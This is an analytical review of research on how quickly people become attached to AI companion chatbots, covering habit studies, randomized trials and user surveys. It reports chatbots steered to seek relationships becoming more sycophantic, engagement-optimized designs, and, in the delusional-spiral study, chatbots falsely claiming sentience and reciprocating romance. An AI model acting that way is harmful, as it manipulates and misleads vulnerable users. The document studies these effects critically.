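| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05, from others bidding for the builders' origami |
| Small Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42, from the same builders for their partner's set |
| Storage box | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59, from people who had to stop two steps early |

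The builders valued their clumsy origami nearly as highly as other people valued experts' origami, for which the average bid was 27 cents. Builders also seem to have expected others to agree. Another 14 students who folded cranes bid 19 cents on average and guessed that a typical student would bid 21 cents.

Effort alone was not enough to make people value something more, because they also had to finish what they were making. Some participants in the Lego experiment built their set and then took it apart. They bid $0.43 for it and $0.29 for their partner's, a difference small enough to be chance. They had spent more time handling the pieces than those who left their sets intact, so mere contact or ownership probably does not explain the effect. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supported the basic finding but attributed it to psychological ownership, the feeling that something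 is one's own, which can go beyond legal ownership.

All these objects were cheap, and the builders made them in one sitting. If the finding carries over to companion apps, it would apply most directly to setting up a character. Ana might choose a name, a face and a personality on her first evening and value the character more because she made it, which would strengthen her bond from the first day. Months of conversation have no obvious last step and might not strengthen it in the same way.

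Ana might also value a companion she had designed simply because it suits her. Norton and colleagues separated effort from fit by using standard boxes and Lego sets that participants couldn't tailor. In companion apps, effort and fit usually occur together. A researcher could separate them by having some users build their own companion and giving others one that someone else built to their specifications.

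### User effort as a retention device

Product designers have turned the idea into practical advice. In *Hooked* (2014), Nir Eyal, a writer on product design, describes a four-step cycle that he calls the Hook model. A trigger, such as a notification or a feeling of boredom, prompts the user to take a simple action. The action brings a variable reward. The user then invests something in the product, such as time, personal data or content, which makes the next cycle more likely and the product more useful.

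Unlike the initiation in Aronson and Mills's experiment, Eyal's investment step comes after the reward, when the user is more willing to do a little work, and requires only a small contribution each time. These contributions also matter because the product can use them. If Ana tells her companion on Tuesday that she is dreading a call with her former boyfriend, the app can store this and message her on Thursday to ask how the call went. Her disclosure has then improved the companion and provided the trigger for her next visit.

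Repeated over months, this process would make a product harder to leave. Ben's companion might store his mistakes in Spanish, his sister's name and the jokes he likes, all of which he would have to explain again if he changed apps. This gives the retention reading a concrete mechanism, since a designer who followed Eyal's advice would expect users' ties to the product to strengthen slowly as their small contributions added up.

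The model is a guide for designers, not an experiment on how attachment develops. It also doesn't distinguish a bond from a switching cost, which is the time, money or trouble involved in changing products. Ben might stay because he doesn't want to repeat himself, yet feel no distress when the service is down. Remembered disclosures also deepen human friendships, as Social Penetration Theory would predict. A companion with a useful memory could produce the same gradual growth in attachment even if its developer had never considered retention.

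### How long habits take

Repetition can make a behaviour automatic without a designer. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose a healthy action, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner, and perform it once a day for 84 days, prompted by the same daily event. Each day, participants rated how automatic the action felt on a scale from 0 to 42, using items such as "I do without thinking". They received £30 for taking part, but nothing for performing the action or forming the habit.

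The researchers fitted a curve to each person's scores:

habit strength on day x = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c sets the speed. The remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each day, about 4% for a typical participant, so the score rises quickly at first and then levels off. On average, this curve fitted the data better than a straight line.

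Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, the curve fitted the data well for 39. Their median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longest times are projections from the curve. Missing a single day lowered the score by only 0.29 points on average, and the habit continued to grow when the person resumed.

Most of the change happens well before day 66, so that figure can make habit formation seem slower than it is. If habit strength starts at zero and reaches 95% of its plateau on day 66, it reaches about 27% after a week, half near day 15 and about 74% on day 30. The fastest person in the study would reach half after about four days, and the slowest after about two months.

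This matters when people report how long it took them to become attached. Suppose, as an analogy, that attachment follows the same curve for Ana and Ben. Ana pays close attention to her feelings and calls herself attached at 30% of the plateau, while Ben doesn't notice until 90%. She would report becoming attached in about 8 days and he would report 51, even though their attachment grew at the same rate.

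Other research confirms that habits often take months to form, but also that the time depends heavily on the behaviour. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four measured how long habits took to form. Two gave medians of 59 and 66 days, and the other two gave means between 91 and 154 days. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit, so the median describes only that minority.

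Singh and colleagues conclude that health habits typically take two to five months to form, although they rated 11 of the 20 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias. They also suggest that simple actions with clear cues and immediate rewards become automatic more easily. Opening a chatbot is a simple action with an immediate reward, so it might become habitual sooner than flossing or eating fruit, but the review covered only healthy behaviours and did not test chatbot use.

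Records of actual behaviour show that the time it takes to form a habit can vary widely. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues analysed more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. They trained a model to predict each person's behaviour from circumstances such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit, and treated a habit as formed once the person's behaviour stopped becoming more predictable. Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* reports averages of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing. Some hospital workers may already have had the habit when monitoring began, which would make it seem to form faster than it did.

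Complexity probably explains part of the gap. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated exercise the most complex of 25 behaviours and handwashing among the simplest. Hospital workers also wash their hands far more often than most people go to the gym. If someone forms a gym habit in six months by going twice a week, it takes 52 repetitions. A nurse who forms a handwashing habit in 12 shifts, washing 20 times a shift, needs 240 repetitions, even though the habit forms in fewer days.

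The same distinction applies to companion apps. If a developer uses notifications to get Ana to open the app four times a day instead of once, her habit may form in fewer days even though each conversation affects her no more than before. Measuring pace per conversation would miss this kind of optimization, while measuring it per day might not distinguish it from Ana's own enthusiasm.

An established habit can also persist after it becomes less rewarding. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* found that the gym members whose visits were most predictable responded least to a programme meant to increase attendance. This is consistent with earlier experiments in which people or animals with a strong habit kept acting on it after the reward had lost its value. Such persistence could be one reason Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots became less appealing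 while markers of attachment grew, although their trials measured attachment, not whether use had become automatic.

### Slow growth as the normal case

The volunteers in Lally and colleagues' study had no company trying to retain them and weren't paid for performing the action, and many of them needed months to form the habit. We should therefore expect repeated behaviour to become habitual slowly unless something speeds it up. A chatbot habit that took two months to form would be unremarkable in an app that nobody had optimized, and also in one whose developer had sent a notification at the same hour every evening to give the habit a stable cue.

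People can form a habit without becoming attached. Ben could open the app after dinner without thinking and feel nothing if it shut down. But attachment depends on contact, and habits bring people back for more of it, so the slow growth of habits probably slows the growth of many attachments too.

Bonding through repetition makes slow growth weaker evidence that an app isn't optimizing for engagement, even when the assumptions about companies are correct. In the earlier example, where every optimizer was impatient, slow growth occurred in 20% of attached users in optimized apps and 60% in other apps, so observing it lowered the probability of optimization from 50% to 25%. Suppose that half of attached users bond mainly through repetition, at a speed the developer can't change, and that 80% of them bond slowly in any app. If the original percentages apply to everyone else, slow growth occurs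 in 50% of attached users in optimized apps and 70% in other apps. Observing it then lowers the probability of optimization only to about 42%.

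## Randomized trials that measure attachment to chatbots week by week

Several teams have tested chatbots by randomly assigning people to use them and following those people for weeks. If users chose their own chatbot, people like Ana might favour the warmest app, and its users would then bond quickly whatever its design.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most directly relevant to the pace of attachment. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user and measured the user's attachment every Friday for a month.

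### Setting a chatbot's warmth

At the warm end of their scale, the chatbot joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed signs of investment in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers moved it between these extremes with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction:

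steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At +1 they add one full copy, which makes the model its most relationship-seeking. At −1 they subtract a copy, which makes it avoid a relationship, and at 0 it behaves as usual.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold in each. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change.

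The researchers steered the model, although instructing it to be warm would have been easier, because users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models given a written instruction moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

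The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably also had a more flattering one, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

### Twenty conversations in four weeks

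The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. It randomly assigned each of them to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), which they kept throughout. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

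After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also rated how much they agreed with statements about attachment. The statement measuring separation distress was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and the dropout rate did not differ between the groups. The researchers paid participants, so the high completion rate is not evidence that they would have come back on their own.

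A second study gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again a month later. Participants in both studies came from the same pool of volunteers, but they were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Comparisons between the two studies are therefore less reliable than comparisons within either.

### Appeal faded while separation distress rose

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (those with a positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. These ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed in the seventh week. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both types and changed little over the month.

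Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all conditions, plus 0.61 points for each unit of λ. These coefficients imply a rise of about 1.3 points a week at the coldest setting and 2.5 at the warmest, or roughly 4 and 8 points between the first Friday and the last.

Attachment can grow gradually even when a chatbot isn't designed to encourage it, since it did so with chatbots steered away from relationships. Warmth made it grow faster, which gives some support to the view that slow growth is evidence against deliberate engineering. But the difference was 1.2 points a week on a 100-point scale, which would be hard to see in any one person.

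Measuring weekly growth also misses much of warmth's effect. Averaged over the month, the warm groups reported 6.0 points more separation distress than the cold groups. Their average settings were 1.5 units apart, so the gap should have widened by about 0.9 points a week, from roughly 4.7 points on the first Friday to 7.4 on the last. On this estimate, which assumes steady change, nearly two thirds of the final gap was already there after five conversations, and someone who began measuring then would see only the rest develop.

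But Kirk and colleagues found that the rise in distress came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a weekend's break, while on the fourth it meant losing the chatbot altogether. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the change in circumstances rather than a stronger bond. Or the bond may have been growing all along and become apparent only when people faced losing the chatbot, much as Ben realised in his third month that he would miss his. Researchers could test this by ending access for some randomly chosen participants after the second week. If their distress rose just as high, the later weeks had added little.

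### Other markers kept other schedules

The parts of attachment measured in this trial changed in different ways over the month. Participants with warm chatbots placed them about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They had formed that view by the end of the first week, and it then stayed stable. Perceived understanding, which combined feeling connected to the AI and feeling understood by it, was 10 points higher in the warm groups. It fell over the month in every group, and fell faster the warmer the chatbot was. An observer could therefore see fast bonding, slow bonding or slow disenchantment in the same month with the same chatbot, depending on which measure they plotted.

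People who talked about their feelings also relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. They scored higher on self-disclosure, meaning how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, by 4 points in the first week and 9 in the fourth. Averaged over the month, the topic had a larger effect on both measures than the chatbot's warmth did. In ordinary use people largely choose their own topics, so faster growth on these measures may reflect Ana's choice of topics more than her app's behavior.

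Giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't, but it had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, and its other effects were mostly small or absent. This counts against one mechanism behind the retention reading, in which the bond deepens as the chatbot's memory gradually fills up. However, a month may be too short to see that effect, and after a year Ben's companion would have far more information about him than these chatbots gathered in 20 short conversations.

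### Moderate warmth produced the most attachment

Engagement ratings, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, at a λ of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model behaved like their own at a λ of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral.

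The peak complicates the contrast between patient and impatient optimizers. A developer who tuned a chatbot on first-session ratings would make it moderately warm, because people like that at once. A developer who tuned it on attachment after a month would probably choose a similar level of warmth, though for a different reason. If so, the speed at which users bonded with the chatbot would not show how far ahead either developer had looked.

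### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep craving the next bet long after betting stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking chatbots begin to separate liking from wanting in the same way. Kirk's team measured liking by ratings of likeability and engagingness, and wanting by separation distress.

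Sadness at an ending is an indirect measure of wanting, so the researchers collected two other measures. At the end of the month, people who had talked to warm chatbots rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial ratings. In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

The other measure was behavioural. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% did so after one session. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, so this measure links attachment more clearly to repeated contact than to the chatbot's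 warmth.

One would also expect excitement to fall and attachment to grow in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people in a deepening human relationship should come to feel better understood, whereas their participants came to feel less understood. They also found no measurable improvement in participants' emotional or social health after a month with a warm chatbot. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that ten minutes a day for four weeks is long enough for benefits to appear.

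To see whether liking and wanting separated within individuals, the researchers fitted a trend line to each person's ratings and sorted people by the direction of the two lines:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. That label is rather strong for what they measured, because they grouped people only by whether each trend rose or fell. Someone whose liking fell by a point and whose distress rose by a point is in the same group as someone with a serious problem. The group is also smaller than chance would predict. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. In most people, wanting and liking rose or fell together.

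### What the pattern reveals about the chatbot

The more useful comparison is between warm and cold chatbots. Kirk and colleagues report that the odds of showing this pattern were 1.28 times as high with a relationship-seeking chatbot, and that about 23 people would have to use one instead of a relationship-avoiding one for one more person to show it. One in 23 is 4.3 percentage points. Two percentages that differ by 4.3 points and have an odds ratio of 1.28 must be about 25% and 21%. (The pair 79% and 75% also fits, but the overall figure of 23.0% rules it out.)

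The likelihood ratio is therefore 25/21, or about 1.2. If we start out thinking Ana's chatbot is equally likely to be warm or cold, learning that she wants it more and likes it less raises the probability that it is warm from 50% to 55%.

The effect was larger for people who talked about their feelings with a warm chatbot, which is closer to how people use companion apps. Their odds were 1.70 times those of people who discussed policy with a cold chatbot, with one extra case for every 11 people. These figures imply rates of about 27% and 18%, again on either side of the overall 23.0%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability to 60%.

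Part of that ratio comes from the topic. Emotional conversation by itself raised the odds 1.27 times, almost the same as warmth did. So Ana's pattern suggests that she has been talking about her feelings about as strongly as it suggests that her chatbot is warm. Observing more users would not separate these two explanations. We would expect about 250 of 1,000 users of the warm chatbot to show the pattern, compared with about 207 of 1,000 users of the other. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, but it could open between two identical chatbots if one app attracted more people who wanted to discuss a breakup.

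We can make a similar estimate for pace, but we have to invent a number for how much people differ. Suppose weekly changes in separation distress follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging 1.3 points for users of the coldest chatbot and 2.5 for users of the warmest. If we start with a 50% probability that a user has the warmest chatbot, seeing no rise in their distress lowers it to 48%. Seeing a rise of 10 points a week, which would be rare with either chatbot, raises it to 60%. If people vary more than we assumed, both observations would change the probability even less.

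### Warmth is not the same as engagement optimization

All these ratios concern relationship-seeking, because the researchers manipulated that trait. Nobody tuned the chatbots to increase use. Participants were paid to talk to them on a fixed schedule. Unlike some companion apps, the chatbots sent no notifications, offered no daily rewards and did not plead with anyone who tried to leave.

The pattern of wanting more and liking less is weaker evidence of engagement optimization than of relationship-seeking design, because many developers make chatbots friendly for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of engagement-optimized apps and 50% of other apps are relationship-seeking. The pattern would then appear in 24.1% of users of optimized apps and 22.9% of users of other apps. The likelihood ratio would drop from 1.2 to 1.06, and the probability that an app is optimized would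 rise from 50% to only 51%.

The true ratio could be higher, because real chatbots that optimize for engagement have tools that the trial left out, which might produce the pattern more often than warmth does. It could also be lower if optimizing for use mostly makes a chatbot more helpful. Settling this would require randomly assigning people to either a chatbot trained on engagement or an otherwise identical one.

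### A companion app against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants submitted screenshots as proof and earned bonuses for keeping it up. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked them whether they had continued.

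Of the 65 people in each group who answered the survey, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika and 40 (62%) had kept playing word games. Only 6 were still using Replika when surveyed, while 26 were still playing. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it was much less so. De Freitas, who thinks users of AI companions do become attached, accepts that the result complicates the idea that these apps are inherently addictive.

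Replika is a commercial app with levels and daily rewards, yet few of these people formed a lasting habit after three weeks of using it nearly every day. They had not sought out a companion, though, so they were more like Ben than Ana. An app could fail to keep most users like Ben and still have a very strong hold on users like Ana. The six who stayed might be the people who matter, but they are too few to study.

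The control group played games that were also designed to bring people back. Guingrich and Graziano chose them partly because, like Replika, they offer something new each day, give small rewards and advertise a subscription. The comparison therefore shows that one such product formed habits better than another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retention features. It also shows that people don't need to feel close to a product to keep coming back to it for weeks.

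Other trials differ on whether attachment grows over weeks. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, people encouraged to talk daily about their lives with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. In an older study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a social chatbot that predates ChatGPT, and liked it less over time. Repeated contact evidently isn't enough to build attachment if the chatbot converses poorly, so slow growth in attachment may partly show that the chatbot is good enough to return to.

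### A voice designed to be more engaging

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial that came nearest to manipulating engagement. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral, professional voice, or a voice instructed to be more emotionally engaging, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 2,539 people joined and 981 finished.

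The engaging voice got the most use, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among the 10% of participants who used the chatbot most, the most common assignment was the engaging voice with no set topic. But in the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

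The researchers initially reported that voice users were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. That comparison is hard to interpret because the assignment changed how long people talked. Someone who spent five minutes a day on text was keener than the average text user, while someone who spent five minutes with the engaging voice was less keen than the average user of that voice. A difference in their dependence could therefore reflect how keen they were rather than the effect of voice.

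People who chose to use ChatGPT more, regardless of their assigned group, ended the month lonelier and more dependent. Because the amount of use wasn't assigned, this can't show whether heavy use made people dependent or whether people who were becoming dependent used it more. Most participants did little beyond the required five minutes, and average use barely changed over the four weeks, so minutes per day would have shown little growth to compare with any change in attachment.

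The trial could easily have missed a modest effect, because average dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little to compare. The timing of the measurements was a bigger problem for studying pace. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence at the end of the first week, after people had used the chatbot, and then adjusted the final scores for that measurement. Someone who became attached within days would have entered the analysis as dependent from the start. If the engaging voice made people dependent that quickly, the adjustment would have removed much of the evidence.

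## Following real users over time

People in the randomized trials talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. Outside trials, people choose a companion, decide how often to open it, and stop when they lose interest. Studies of such users are closer to Ana's and Ben's situations, but it is hard to separate the chatbot's influence from whatever led each person to it.

### Early bonds with Replika and Mitsuku

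*A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), a doctoral thesis, brings together three studies of Replika users, published between 2021 and 2023. In the first, 18 people in established relationships with Replika recalled how they had grown closer to it. The second, the 12-week interview study of new users, attributed the variation between relationships to rewards such as self-reflection and drawbacks such as technical faults. The first study probably missed much of this variation because it included nobody whose interest had faded early.

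The third study, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), questioned 28 new users every two weeks and found at least four patterns in how the depth of their conversations changed. The range of topics sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured, and even conversations about daily activities could feel intimate to users. A measure of closeness based on the number of topics might therefore fall even as the user felt closer to the chatbot.

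Guingrich and Graziano cite this line of research to support the claim that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. This is compatible with bonds deepening over 12 weeks if "form" means only that a relationship has begun.

Croes and Antheunis saw the reverse with Mitsuku, an older chatbot. They told van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, that their participants, mostly students, enjoyed the first conversation but were more disappointed with each one that followed. Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible replies. The Replika users had sought out a companion, while the students had joined an experiment, so either the people or the software could explain the difference in results.

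Later work suggests that the software mattered. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), most of them from Microsoft, also recruited participants but gave them newer chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with their assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while another 60 carried on as usual. The researchers balanced the groups on gender, mental health conditions and previous use of AI. Every week, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they felt "attached to" the chatbot.

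Attachment rose by an average of 61% in the active group and 28% in the other group. The difference of 33 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64. By the end, 45 of the 89 active users were more attached than at the start. One ChatGPT user wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

The percentages make the change look larger than it was. A one-point rise on the scale counts as 100% from a rating of 1 but 25% from a rating of 4, and the average rating was 2.58, below the neutral point. Withdrawal symptoms, the measure closest to separation distress, rose by similar amounts in both groups (18% and 16%). The researchers also did not find that the gap between the groups widened from week to week. The study therefore supports the view that attachment can grow within five weeks, but provides little evidence about how fast it grows.

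Novelty could still have affected the result. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports on caregivers who had ten sessions with a robot over five weeks. It notes that researchers have not clearly defined how long the "honeymoon period" lasts, so even five weeks might be too short to see it end.

### A new chatbot for people who already have one

A user's earlier relationships with chatbots may also affect how quickly the next one develops. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited people who already used Replika or Character.AI and introduced them to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had short instructions to act as a companion, listen and keep its replies brief, and could draw on earlier sessions.

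Participants chatted with Study Bot once a week for four weeks. After each session they answered the same questions about it that they had previously answered about their own companion, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows how far Study Bot scored below their own companion on three of the 22 measures.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
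| Involvement in the conversation | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Expected distress without it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

After one conversation, people saw the new chatbot, Study Bot, much as they saw their own companion. In the second session they were disappointed, but from the third their views of the two began to converge again. Sixteen of the 22 measures showed this pattern. People's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot, which Hwang and colleagues interpret as a carry-over from one relationship to the next.

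This suggests that how quickly users become attached depends partly on their history. If Ana has spent a year with another companion, she may bring her habits of confiding and her expectations of warmth to the new app and become attached within days. The new app would then seem to have caused an attachment that came largely from her time with the previous one. However, the study had no comparison group of people without a companion. Some people also give everything high ratings, which would produce a correlation between the two sets of scores even if nothing had carried over.

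By the fourth week, participants felt almost as attached to Study Bot as to their own companion, but they still expected losing it to distress them less. Four short conversations may be enough to recreate some parts of a bond but not others.

Dropout probably doesn't explain the convergence. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 95 in the second and 84 in the fourth. If nobody's opinion changed after the second week and the gap narrowed only because 11 disappointed people left, those 11 would have had to rate their attachment to Study Bot about 5 points lower than their attachment to their own companion, when the largest possible gap is 6. This estimate treats the gaps as simple averages.

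The dip in week two also shows how much a study's length matters. If Hwang and colleagues had stopped then, they would have seen only fading enthusiasm. The Mitsuku study continued for seven conversations, so a brief early dip is less likely to explain its result.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to many different characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

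Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average in the first survey would be expected to be 0.43 standard deviations above average in the second. Heavier early users also later sought more companionship and disclosed more. Each standard deviation of early use roughly doubled the odds that a person was still using chatbots. How long someone had been on the platform did not detectably predict whether they continued.

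Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that engagement reinforces itself. That may be true, but stable differences between people would produce much the same pattern. If Ana is lonely in both years and Ben in neither, she will use the app more than he does in both surveys, even though neither of them uses it more in the second year than in the first. With only two surveys, it is hard to distinguish such stable differences from a habit that builds on itself.

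The panel offers some evidence of change within individuals. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, 173 had described their relationships with them in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did so a year later. But more of them also mentioned several kinds of use in the second survey, which made companionship more likely to be among them. The share who described a chatbot specifically as a supportive companion rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%.

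### When the average rises but nobody changes

The 331 people had all continued using chatbots, so they can't represent everyone who started. This is survivorship bias, and it can make a bond appear to grow slowly.

Suppose an app gains 1,000 users on the same day. Within a week, 200 of them are attached and score 70 out of 100, while the other 800 are unattached and score 20. No one's score changes after that. Each month, 10% of the remaining attached users and half of the remaining unattached users leave.

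| Months later | Attached users left | Unattached users left | Average attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 30 |
| 1 | 180 | 400 | 36 |
| 3 | 146 | 100 | 50 |
| 6 | 106 | 13 | 65 |

Everyone who became attached to this app did so in the first week. But someone who surveyed its current users each month would see average attachment more than double in half a year, and might conclude that people bond with the app gradually.

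Engagement optimization could even make attachment appear to grow more slowly. Suppose the developer adds daily rewards that don't change anyone's attachment but persuade more unattached users to stay, so that a quarter of them leave each month instead of half. After three months, about 338 unattached users remain instead of 100, so average attachment is 35 instead of 50.

Following the same people avoids this illusion if researchers start on the first day and track those who leave. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and about half had used it for over a year. Their panel therefore missed anyone who became attached or quit in the first few weeks, when fast and slow bonding would differ most.

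Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the main analysis recorded their use as zero. Zero is the right value for use, but recording a former user's attachment as zero would be a mistake, since people can quit while still attached, perhaps because the attachment worries them.

Many others dropped out of the survey but may have kept using the app. Nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment website. Among all participants, heavier users were less likely to return, the opposite of the pattern in the imaginary cohort. The researchers adjusted for the characteristics that predicted who came back, but couldn't adjust for anything they hadn't measured.

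### Romance in long conversations

Surveys months apart also miss what happens within a conversation. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking in their conversations. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on about 78% of a test sample.

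Moore and colleagues then estimated how long conversations continued after each message, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as they did after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

Having more free time could lead a user both to declare love and to keep talking, so the two may occur together even if declarations of love don't prolong conversations. Suppose that Ana exchanges 20 messages about errands with her companion on busy evenings and 60 affectionate ones on free evenings. Halfway through, 10 messages remain in the errand conversations and 30 in the affectionate ones. An affectionate message at the midpoint is therefore followed by three times as many messages as one about errands, even if Ana would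 have talked for just as long on her free evenings about something else. Accounting for a message's position in the conversation doesn't solve this, because both messages are already at the midpoint.

The reverse could also be true, with people becoming affectionate because they have settled in for a long talk. Moore and colleagues write that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do so within the next three messages, so it may often have been following the user's lead.

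The sample also included no ordinary users. If romantic messages precede equally long conversations among people who come to no harm, the pattern wouldn't help identify harmful use. To test whether a chatbot lengthens conversations by returning affection, a trial could randomly vary whether it does so and let people talk for as long as they like. Kirk and colleagues randomized warmth, but they asked for conversations of five to ten minutes, so their trial could not measure this effect well.

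### What users bring and what developers change

Loneliness is an obvious reason people bond at different speeds. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of why users respond differently to similar chatbots, cites research by Xie and Pentina finding that distressed, isolated people could become attached to Replika when it offered emotional support. Chandra and colleagues recruited lonely people because they hoped to see larger effects. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* suggests that such users may want a substitute for human connection rather than novelty or entertainment, in which case they might keep using a chatbot after the novelty wears off.

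It is hard to tell whether loneliness leads to attachment or attachment to loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that, in a sample from Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but that among these users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The study surveyed each person only once, so it couldn't show which led to the other.

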